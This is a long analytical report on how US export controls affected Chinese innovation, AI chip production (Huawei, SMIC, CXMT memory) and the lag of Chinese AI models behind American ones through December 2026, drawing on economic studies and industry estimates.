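Huawei's research spending grew more slowly after the company was listed in 2019. According to figures that Hayakawa and Yang take from its annual reports, spending grew by about 19 per cent a year from 2015 to 2018 and about 12 per cent a year from 2018 to 2022. The increase from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018 to 161.5 billion in 2022 is therefore not enough to show a strong response to the listing. However, Huawei's revenue also fell sharply in 2021, and a company under ordinary commercial pressure might well have cut its research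 budget.

### Fewer patents, mostly where American colleagues left

*Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), used patents to measure what firms' research produced. It identified 182 firms on the Entity List or affiliated with organisations on it. For its main estimates, it matched firms added between 2013 and 2019 with others in the same sector that had similar patent records. The sanctioned firms' patent applications fell by 9.9 per cent, or by 14.0 per cent after adjusting for quality, measured by how often later patents cited each one.

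Firms that had earlier worked with American inventors account for the whole decline. Their applications fell by roughly 19 per cent, according to the study's coefficients, while those of firms with no such history rose by more than half. The rise was not statistically significant among firms that filed at least one patent in a given year, so it mostly reflects firms applying in more years rather than filing many more patents at a time.

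The United States had not forbidden all joint research with these firms, but collaboration dropped after it put them on the list. A Chinese firm can buy a component from another supplier much more easily than it can replace an experienced American colleague who knows which approaches have already failed. Firms with American collaborators probably also differed in other ways, such as depending more on American technology, so losing those colleagues may not be the only reason their patenting fell.

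The most innovative firms suffered least. For those in the top tenth of their industry by past patents, the estimated fall in total patent applications was close to zero. This matters because a country's progress towards frontier AI depends much more on its best firms than on its average ones. These firms filed fewer patents abroad, but that may be partly because they no longer expected to sell much there. Cao and colleagues note that losing foreign markets reduces the incentive to file foreign patents.

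### Why the studies disagree

Zhang et al. (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, found that publicly traded firms increased both research spending and patent applications after the United States added them to the Entity List. Yu, Wang and Zhang, in *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation*, examined an earlier period and found that export controls harmed innovation in the short run but pushed firms to innovate for themselves in the long run.

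| Study | Control and period | Research spending | Patents or innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 product rule, data to 2013 | Up 49.1% | Up 41.3% |
| Yu and colleagues | Entity List, 2010–2017 | Squeezed at first | Down at first, later up |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List, firms added 2013–2019 | Not measured | Down 9.9% |
| Hu and colleagues | Entity List, 2013–2022 | Up 16.58% relative to firm size | Little change or down |
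| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List, 2015–2022 | No significant change | Not measured |
| Zhang et al. | Entity List, 2017–2022 | Up | Up |

The type of control probably explains much of the gap between the top row and the others. In 2007 an affected firm lost access to particular products, but it could still buy other American goods, work with American inventors and export to American customers. It had a reason to innovate and most of what it needed. The Entity List gives a firm a stronger reason to innovate but takes away more of what it needs. Moderate denial may therefore produce more innovation at the firms it hits than severe denial does.

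This cannot explain why studies of the Entity List disagree. They disagree partly because they include different firms. Zhang et al. used publicly traded firms of all kinds, while Cao and colleagues used firms with at least three years of patenting, whether or not they were publicly traded. A firm that had never filed a patent before it was added to the Entity List could raise the average in the first sample but would have been less likely to qualify for the second.

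The studies also count different things as patents. Liu and colleagues included utility models, a lesser kind of Chinese patent that protects small practical improvements and is easier to get. Cao and colleagues excluded them. The choice matters because the Chinese government rewarded firms for filing patents. CSIS's *Are Patents Indicative of Chinese Innovation?* describes a national strategy for 2011 to 2020 that equated patents with innovation and led to many awards for small design tweaks. In *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* (2024), Boeing, Brandt and colleagues used a language model to rate the importance of patents from their abstracts and found that the average declined from 2000 to 2010 before recovering. In a 2025 summary of their research, however, Boeing and colleagues concluded that Chinese patenting had become narrower and less innovative over time.

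Easy patents cannot account for the whole increase after 2007, because Liu and colleagues also found a rise in invention patents that the Chinese patent office later granted after examination. But a firm under pressure to show progress can file more applications without inventing more, so a rise in applications is weaker evidence of invention than an equal rise in patents that other inventors later cite.

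Timing could in principle reconcile these findings, if firms lose at first and gain later. The finding by Yu and colleagues fits that pattern, as does the model in which growth is slow early and faster afterwards. The other evidence fits it badly. Research and patenting rose within about two years of the 2007 rule, with no initial slump, and the revenue losses that Albertson and colleagues measured kept growing for five years. Most Chinese firms on the Entity List were added after 2018, so a late recovery may still come, but existing studies give little reason to count on one.

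### Gains among suppliers

Liu and colleagues also studied 1,321 Chinese suppliers of the controlled products. These suppliers' patent applications related to those products rose by 361 per cent relative to suppliers of the products that BIS had dropped. Applications started very low, at about one a year for every 50 suppliers, and rose to between four and five.

The suppliers' total research spending and their other patents did not rise significantly. The suppliers appear to have redirected their research towards goods that Chinese customers could no longer import, which is some of the best evidence that a country can gain capability without much extra effort. This also fits what happened to the toolmakers, who gained customers when Chinese chipmakers began to doubt their foreign suppliers.

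But the tax records that identify the suppliers begin only in 2014. Liu and colleagues had to assume that whoever supplied an affected firm in 2014 had also done so before 2007. Some of these companies may have won the business only later, because they had developed a good substitute. The sample would then over-represent successful innovators, and the 361 per cent figure would be too high.

Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern using patent citations instead of sales. Patenting rose in upstream fields, whose inventions the sanctioned fields had built on, and fell in downstream fields, which built on the sanctioned ones. (The study's conclusion places the rise in downstream fields, but its tables show it in upstream ones.) Unsanctioned firms working in the same fields as sanctioned ones also filed about 7 per cent fewer patents.

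If chips follow this pattern, denial helps companies that make tools and materials for chip factories and hurts those that use chips, including AI developers. But not all studies agree about suppliers. Yu and colleagues found that the controls mainly held back innovation at state-owned firms, firms that depended on imports and firms upstream in the supply chain.

### Rare earths and an older blockade

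China has also imposed restrictions of its own. In 2010, during a dispute with Japan over the Senkaku Islands, it cut its export quotas for rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and many electronic products. According to Liu and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Laura Alfaro and three co-authors found that the cuts prompted alternative supply and innovation around the world in industries that use a lot of rare earths. Albertson and colleagues add that these industries also increased their exports outside China.

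The case shows that the mechanism behind the acceleration claim is real and also operates outside China. But the countries that lost supplies in 2010 included the world's technological leaders, and they kept their engineers, machines and research partners. A chipmaker without EUV machines also has no comparable way to reduce its need for them, whereas a manufacturer can design a motor that uses less of an expensive metal and a mining company can open a mine elsewhere.

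Innovation did not bring independence from Chinese supply either. When China restricted rare earths again in 2025, fifteen years after the first warning, some foreign carmakers had to stop production lines within months.

Liu and colleagues also cite Réka Juhász's finding that the blockade of France during the Napoleonic Wars led French producers to adopt mechanised cotton spinning, with lasting benefits for the industry. This is good evidence that shelter from foreign competition can build an industry. But France was adopting machinery that Britain already used, so the case is better evidence that shelter can help a country catch up than that it can help a country reach the frontier first.

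### What comparisons between firms leave out

A comparison between firms misses fear of denial that both groups share, as the YMTC example showed, and it also misses government support for both groups. Suppose that, in the invented table of research spending, fear of denial had led the Chinese government to support research at every firm, adding 30 to each group's spending. Without denial, the affected firms would then have spent 110, not 140, so denial really raised their spending by 50. The comparison still gives an estimate of 20, because the extra 30 is in both groups' spending and cancels out in the subtraction.

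Hayakawa and Yang acknowledge this possibility in a footnote to their finding of no change. The possibility is serious because much of China's response was national. The 2020 tax exemptions covered most chip companies, whether or not they were on the Entity List, and the Big Fund could invest in both listed and unlisted companies. Firm-level studies therefore probably understate how much denial raised China's total effort.

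Comparing firms on and off the list also fails to detect harm common to both groups. If the nationwide rules of October 2022 slowed both equally, the comparison would show no effect. These studies are therefore least informative about the controls that matter most for AI.

Adding up the results for individual firms can also mislead because subsidies to sanctioned firms may come at the expense of others. Liu and colleagues cite a paper by Dzhamilya Nigmatulina, subtitled "How Sanctioned Firms Won and Russia Lost", which found that sanctioned Russian firms did better after the annexation of Crimea in 2014 because the government subsidised them.

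Patents and research spending are also poor measures of frontier capability. China IPR's *Using and Misusing Chinese Patent Data* (2026) points out that patent counts reflect commercial strategy and government incentives as well as invention. Even a patent for a genuine invention does not show that a factory can mass-produce a chip with few defects. Research spending figures, both in these studies and from Allen's equipment makers, include money spent recreating foreign parts as well as money spent inventing better ones. Open repositories of AI code and models are more direct evidence of frontier capability.

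An average across hundreds of firms is also a poor guide to the few on which frontier AI depends. Huawei is not publicly traded, so studies of listed firms leave it out. Even a study that includes Huawei may give it no more weight than a company with a handful of patents.

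## What the effort has produced in chips

AI chips are better evidence of capability than patents or research budgets, because customers can test them and analysts can estimate how many exist. Huawei supplies about half of China's domestic AI chips. In 2026 it will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, according to the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia will make about four times as many chips, each rated as roughly seven times as powerful.

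### Chip design

Denial restricts chip design less than the later stages of production. In July 2025 the United States agreed to let American companies sell chip-design software to China again (Electronics360, *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them*, 2026). By April 2026 Dishan, a Shanghai start-up, was verifying a prototype of a 2 nm AI chip. The research firm TrendForce thinks Dishan may struggle to find a Chinese factory that can make the chip.

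Huawei's current generation, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor but different memory. To answer a user's question, a chip first processes the whole question, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then generates the answer piece by piece, rereading the model's data from memory each time. The 950PR has slower memory and suits the first stage. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has the fast memory that the second stage needs, and developers can also use it to train models.

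| | Arithmetic (petaflops, 4-bit) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 2 | 1.6 | $12,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 2 | 4 | $37,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13.5 | 8 | $40,000 |

Huawei's Ascend 950DT is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. The H100 began shipping in 2022, so Epoch AI puts Huawei about four years behind in chip performance. It expects the gap in rated performance to widen from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027. The first Ascend chip to come close to the B200, an Nvidia chip from late 2024, is due in late 2028.

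The next chip from Cambricon, a Beijing company, appears to be faster than Huawei's chips. A brokerage report quoted in 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%* credits it with more than 700 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic, about 70 per cent of the H100's speed.

Specifications are a poor guide to how well a chip works with real software, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. According to a leaked transcript described in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek equated 16,000 Huawei chips with about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. That four-to-one ratio is more favorable to Huawei than the B300 comparison, possibly because memory speed mattered as much as arithmetic speed for DeepSeek's work.

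Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its new system links up to 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. However, every chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with every other at full speed, whereas distant chips in Huawei's system share connections that can become congested. Huawei has not published measurements showing how much this affects performance.

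### Fabrication at SMIC

SMIC's best production process fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC's next process should increase its density by only about 20 per cent, and Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay roughly twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

A designer can compensate with a larger die, the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one (the yield) is

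*Y* = e^(−*DA*)

where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a process that yields 70 per cent on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. The same process would yield only 12 per cent on a die of 800 square millimetres.

This probably explains why the 950 is less powerful than the 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025. McGuire notes the drop in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, and takes it as a possible sign that Huawei is struggling to make powerful chips at home. Huawei cut the size of each die from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, that would raise the yield from about 18 to 35 per cent. More dies would also fit on each wafer, so SMIC would get about 3.3 times as many good dies per wafer. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came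 from TSMC, whose process was mature enough for the larger size.

SMIC's position limits the quality of Chinese chips more than their number. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But phone chips and other products need some of that capacity, and Electronics360 reports that SMIC's yields are getting worse as it moves to quadruple patterning, which patterns a single layer four times. Even so, Huawei is short of memory before it is short of processors.

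### High-bandwidth memory

CXMT, China's leading maker of working memory, sent samples of HBM3 to Huawei and others in 2025. Samsung, SK Hynix and the American company Micron were then preparing to mass-produce HBM4, two generations later. Analysts cited by DIGITIMES put CXMT three to four years behind these companies.

Volume production of HBM keeps slipping. CXMT had planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026, but *CXMT HBM3 timeline slips, mass production unlikely in 2026* (Tsai) cites Korean media reports of delays. According to The Investor, CXMT has since begun making small quantities of the next generation, HBM3E, for Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit to test, and plans to expand production in 2027. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume in late November 2026.

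CXMT needs EUV machines less urgently than SMIC. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* points out that Micron avoided EUV for several generations of memory by repeating DUV exposures, and predicts that CXMT can do the same. For now, CXMT's output is limited by its ability to stack memory chips in quantity and get most of the stacks to work.

Until 2026 Chinese companies could rely on foreign memory they had bought in advance. Epoch AI estimates that they accumulated about 13 million stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect. Huawei will probably use up its share by the end of 2026.

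Smugglers supply some of the rest. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) recounts one of their methods, as described by The Information, an American technology publication. US rules ban exports of HBM on its own, but restrict finished chips according to their processors. Smugglers therefore have Samsung or SK Hynix memory attached to processors too weak for data centres, ship these to Hong Kong and carry them over the border in luggage. Workshops in China then melt the solder, keep the memory and throw the processors away. Many of the memory stacks crack or warp along the way. A broker in Shenzhen said that a unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier.

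Huawei has asked some customers to find their own memory. The 950DT needs four stacks, so at the broker's price the memory alone would cost $16,000.

### Lithography and the targets of 2015

Chinese scientists in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen have reportedly built a prototype EUV machine. According to CSIS, the team included former ASML engineers and used parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. Press reports in December 2025 said the machine would probably make its first working chips between 2028 and 2030. A factory would also need copies that run reliably day and night, and Chinese suppliers would have to make the parts the team took from ASML machines. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced lithography machines before the end of the decade.

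China is furthest from independence in lithography, which limits what SMIC can make. A TrendForce analyst told Electronics360 that Chinese companies had made real technical progress in etching, cleaning and polishing, but that lithography was still "the most significant bottleneck". The results against the Made in China 2025 targets follow the same pattern.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Half of the equipment for 90 to 32 nm by 2020 | Almost certainly missed, since the share of all equipment was 9.6 to 15% in 2023 |
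| 70% of chips made in China by 2025 | About 30% |
| 30% of the equipment for 20 to 14 nm by 2025 | Unclear, though the share of all equipment was 35% |
| A Chinese immersion DUV machine by 2025 | Chipmakers apparently cannot yet rely on one |
| A Chinese EUV machine before 2030 | Prototype reported |

The equipment target was for machines that make fairly advanced chips. CSIS counts the 35 per cent as beating it, but the recent gains were probably mostly in machines for older chips. Naura, for example, reportedly supplies 60 per cent of one type of furnace for SMIC's 28 nm production.

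### Huawei's output and prices

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 total includes chips with memory from four different sources.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese, slower than HBM |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly from the stockpile |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
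| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory. The 910C is the most powerful of the three on paper, so the share of Huawei's computing power that depends on foreign memory is higher, at about 43 per cent. The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high, since it assumes CXMT's production grew quickly during 2026.

Epoch AI converts these chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total rated computing performance. Huawei's output in 2026 comes to about 880,000, compared with 23 million for Nvidia.

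In the summer of 2026 Huawei raised its quoted price for the 950DT to more than 250,000 yuan, up 20 to 50 per cent in two months depending on the contract, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Bloomberg put the summer's increase for Huawei's best chip at 60 per cent, according to AInauten's *Huawei Lifted Prices for Its Best AI Chip By 60% This Summer*. Reuters attributes the increases to the cost of scarce memory, and Bloomberg to demand outstripping supply. The two explanations are compatible, because customers who badly want chips will pay for smuggled memory. Cambricon and two smaller companies raised their prices by similar amounts.

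A company with 1 billion yuan to spend could have ordered between 4,800 and 6,000 of these chips at the earlier price. By September it could order at most 4,000. Some of the growth in Chinese AI spending therefore reflects higher chip prices rather than more chips.

The price increase also made Huawei's 950DT worse value for money. Nvidia's B300 would provide about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar if the 950DT sold for about $20,000, as Epoch AI had assumed, but the ratio is about 6.3 at $37,000. Huawei can charge this much because few of its customers can buy the B300.

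### Did Huawei make 200,000 chips or 800,000?

In June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler gave Congress the same figure, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). The research firm IDC later found that Huawei had shipped about 812,000 in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

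Both figures could be right. A letter to Lutnick from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) describes the estimate as the number that Huawei could "indigenously manufacture", while IDC counted what Huawei shipped, wherever the parts came from. By McGuire's count, Huawei got nearly three million dies from TSMC through shell companies, enough for up to 1.5 million 910Cs at two dies each. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and Korean memory. With stocks of these foreign parts, Huawei could ship 800,000 chips in a year when Chinese factories could not have made all the parts for 200,000.

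Other estimates for 2025 differ because they count different things. According to McGuire, SemiAnalysis thought that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because of the memory shortage. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei to Double Output of AI Chip as Nvidia Wavers in China* (2025) reports that Bloomberg's sources expected about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double the 2025 level, which implies about 300,000 of that one model in 2025. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts 2.12 million high-end chips from all Chinese suppliers in 2026, up 136 per cent, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. IDC's count for 2025 was higher, at 1.65 million Chinese cards, presumably because it included less powerful ones.

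Epoch AI assumes that Huawei made about 610,000 910Cs between late 2024 and the end of 2025, about twice what Bloomberg's figure implies for 2025. Someone may have counted dies as chips, which would double the total, or Huawei may have used its foreign stocks faster than Bloomberg's sources expected. The figure of 800,000 is a better guide to what Chinese customers received, while 200,000 is closer to what China could make for itself. However, American officials had a reason to prefer a low number because they wanted to show that their controls worked.

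### Why market share is a poor measure

Domestic companies' share of a country's chip market rises when they produce more, but also when foreign companies are shut out. Suppose a country buys 1,000,000 AI chips a year, 100,000 of them domestic. Denial then cuts off most imports, and the next year the country gets 600,000 chips, 300,000 of them domestic. Domestic output has tripled and domestic market share has risen fivefold, from 10 to 50 per cent, but the country gets 40 per cent fewer chips than the year before.

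Estimates of the Chinese share also differ widely. IDC's figures for 2025 give Chinese companies 41 per cent of about 4 million cards, Nvidia 55 per cent and its American competitor AMD 4 per cent, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that TrendForce put the Chinese share of the AI server market at 66 per cent in 2025 and forecast 79 per cent for 2026. These figures include chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves. CSIS cites another TrendForce forecast, which gives Chinese companies 50 per cent of the AI chip market in 2026.

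IDC's figures allow a rough test of whether China's total supply of AI chips grew in 2026. If all Chinese suppliers raised their output by the 88 per cent that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei, they would ship about 3.1 million cards. China would then need 900,000 imported cards to match the 2025 total, and it probably received far fewer. If output rose by the 136 per cent in DIGITIMES's forecast, Chinese suppliers would ship 3.9 million cards and China would need only about 100,000 imports. China's total supply may therefore have fallen in 2026 while the domestic share rose sharply.

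The number of cards Nvidia sold in China in 2025 overstates the computing power it supplied, because the chips it could sell there were weak. The best of them, the H20, has less than a sixth of the processing power of an H100. Even if all 2.2 million of Nvidia's cards were H20s, they were equivalent to at most 370,000 H100s. Huawei's 800,000 chips were equivalent to at most about 630,000 H100s, even if all of them were 910Cs. Together, the two companies therefore supplied the equivalent of up to 1 million H100s in 2025.

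Huawei accounts for 880,000 of the 2026 total of about 960,000. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in its best quarter would add the other 80,000 or so, assuming H200s sold for $30,000 each. On these figures, Huawei's share of the two companies' computing power rose from 63 to 92 per cent from 2025 to 2026, while the total hardly changed. The true 2025 total was probably somewhat lower, so there may have been modest growth, and other Chinese designers also produced more. The calculation also undervalues the H20, whose fast memory made it better at running models than its arithmetic speed suggests.

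Beijing could have had a much larger total supply of chips, with a lower domestic share. The roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 had more processing power than all the Nvidia cards in IDC's count for 2025. According to The Asia Business Daily's *US Commerce Secretary*, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by the end of 2025, over twice Huawei's entire output for 2026.

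Market shares also tend to leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (plausibly 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power.

### Will localization pay off later?

Supporters of localization accept that China has fewer and worse chips for now. They argue that Chinese firms will learn by doing and have guaranteed customers, and that China could end up with a tool industry that no foreign government can cut off.

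China has guaranteed customers for its chip industry. It has ordered state-funded data centres to use Chinese AI chips and, according to a TrendForce analyst, now licenses new chip factories only if a minimum share of their equipment is Chinese. Demand from private companies is strong too. Reuters reports that the chip designer Iluvatar CoreX doubled the number of chips it plans to ship to ByteDance in 2026, to 100,000, and handed over chips it had meant to use itself. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at one data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TrendForce. That is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

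There is some evidence of learning. If American officials were right that Huawei could make at most 200,000 chips from Chinese parts in 2025, it made great progress in 2026, when up to 990,000 of its chips could have had Chinese memory. But three quarters of those are 950PRs, which avoid the HBM problem by not using HBM.

Chinese toolmakers are also moving into new fields. Naura and others are developing machines to assemble HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production*. In March 2026 Naura unveiled a machine for bonding chips on top of one another. But Chinese companies still buy such machines abroad. Besi is the leading maker of one type, and China's share of its sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter.

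Chip bonding may offer a way round the lack of EUV. Huawei plans to stack layers of logic circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors into the same area without printing them smaller. It says its first phone chip of this kind, in 2026, has 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor. Few of the machines needed for the first two-layer designs are under export controls, and Chinese companies have decades of experience in packaging chips. Denial may well have pushed Huawei towards this technique sooner. However, stacking large AI processors will be much harder than stacking phone chips, which are small and run cool. Huawei does not plan an Ascend chip with LogicFolding until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack much denser circuits.

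China's most hopeful numbers are in memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same two years, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from 2.7 to 9 times. Together, these figures imply that Nvidia could produce about 200 times as much total computing power as Huawei in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028, if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. Huawei would then produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than it produces in 2026 with HBM from all sources, because much of the new Chinese memory would only replace the foreign stockpile.

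Epoch AI also works out an optimistic case for 2030, in which Chinese HBM production grows eighteenfold from the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, about half to three quarters of what Nvidia produces in 2026. Even in this case, Huawei would be more than four years behind Nvidia in volume.

These forecasts don't cover what would have happened without denial. Huawei would presumably have remained a TSMC customer, and its processors could have been made with the same processes as Nvidia's. Chinese AI developers would have had far more computing power. SMIC could have bought EUV machines, but many of its advanced customers might have stayed with TSMC, and Chinese toolmakers would have found it harder to get their machines into factories. Localization therefore probably follows the pattern in the patent studies, with toolmakers and memory makers gaining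 while AI developers pay higher prices for scarcer chips.

As in the earlier model, this exchange is worthwhile only for goals far enough in the future. Nearly all the benefits of localization would arrive after 2030, too late to help Chinese developers if the most important advances in AI come before then.

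## Whether Chinese AI models reached the frontier sooner

Chinese AI models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips. Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's in performance, but by most measures the best Chinese models of 2026 trailed the best American ones by two to eight months. No Chinese model has taken the overall lead. Technology denial has clearly not shut China out of advanced AI, but it is much harder to tell whether denial shortened or lengthened the lag.

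### Counting the months

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI calculates how long it had been since the best American model was no better than the best Chinese model available that day, counting scores within one point as equal. It found that this lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The lag was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The comparison covers models up to December 2025.

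Small choices of method change the estimated lag a lot. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and Epoch AI gives it 151.6 points. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, has about 153.5. The lag is more than eight months if measured from GPT-5, whose score is closer to Kimi's, but five months if measured from Gemini 3 Pro, which passed Kimi's score.

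Analysts often compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, available only through their developer's service. This is close to comparing China with the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI found that open-weight models were an average of four months behind closed ones from January to May 2026. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When it required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months.

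The average gap over those months was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so even the six-month figure may understate how far behind the open models are.

### Eight months or two for the same model

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. According to DeepSeek's own results, the model was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old.

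CAISI borrowed its method from school testing. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and assumes that a model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *δ*)))

CAISI then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, weighting hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally. It rescales ability so that 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about twelve times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

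| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and nearly matched it in science, but fell far behind in the other three areas. PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are not public. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks or accidentally train it on the questions, so unpublished tests are usually a better guide to ability. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly.

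There are reasons to doubt the eight-month estimate. Two benchmarks on which DeepSeek did badly, the hacking challenges and the abstract puzzles, carry a lot of weight because each makes up a whole subject in the test. Outsiders cannot check PortBench, and the Commerce Department has an interest in finding that its controls are working. On an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 and was only 2.2 months behind, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*.

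But like CAISI, *How far behind are open models?* found a longer lag on private tests. Across 17 benchmarks, open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones. This makes a lag of eight months more believable than two for difficult new work, though two months may be fair for the kinds of task that public benchmarks cover.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the gap between the two countries at 2.7 per cent. This cannot be compared directly with a gap of eight months, because converting a difference in scores into time requires knowing how fast scores are rising. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek was 3 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 in CAISI's competition mathematics and 34 behind on PortBench. Models that have nearly solved a test score close together, even if they differ greatly at harder work.

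### The gap in December 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares these and earlier open models on a second Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time. It measures the lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score to the day the open model's weights were released.

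| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo (2026) | United States | 175 |

The lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro grew from 64 days when Moonshot published the weights to 93 days by 3 December. A lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, so it is shortest just after a release. Moonshot had offered K3.1 Pro through its own service since 23 October, 12 days before it published the weights. The lag was 52 days if measured on that earlier date.

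Standings on the Artificial Analysis index that put DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind changed even more quickly. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Kimi scored 55 in October, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). Artificial Analysis changes the tests in this index from one version to the next, which may explain part of the difference. Claims in late October that China had almost caught up, or in early December that it was falling behind again, mostly reflected the timing of model releases.

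Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November and said it rivalled the models of Anthropic and OpenAI. The company has not released the weights, so comparisons of open-weight models leave it out. If Alibaba is right, the best Chinese model is closer to the frontier than Kimi is.

American laboratories also have better models than they have released. In December, Anthropic published performance data that included three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the last was a marked improvement on Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too, but if the American ones are further ahead of released models than the Chinese ones are, the real lag is longer than the one Raschka gives.

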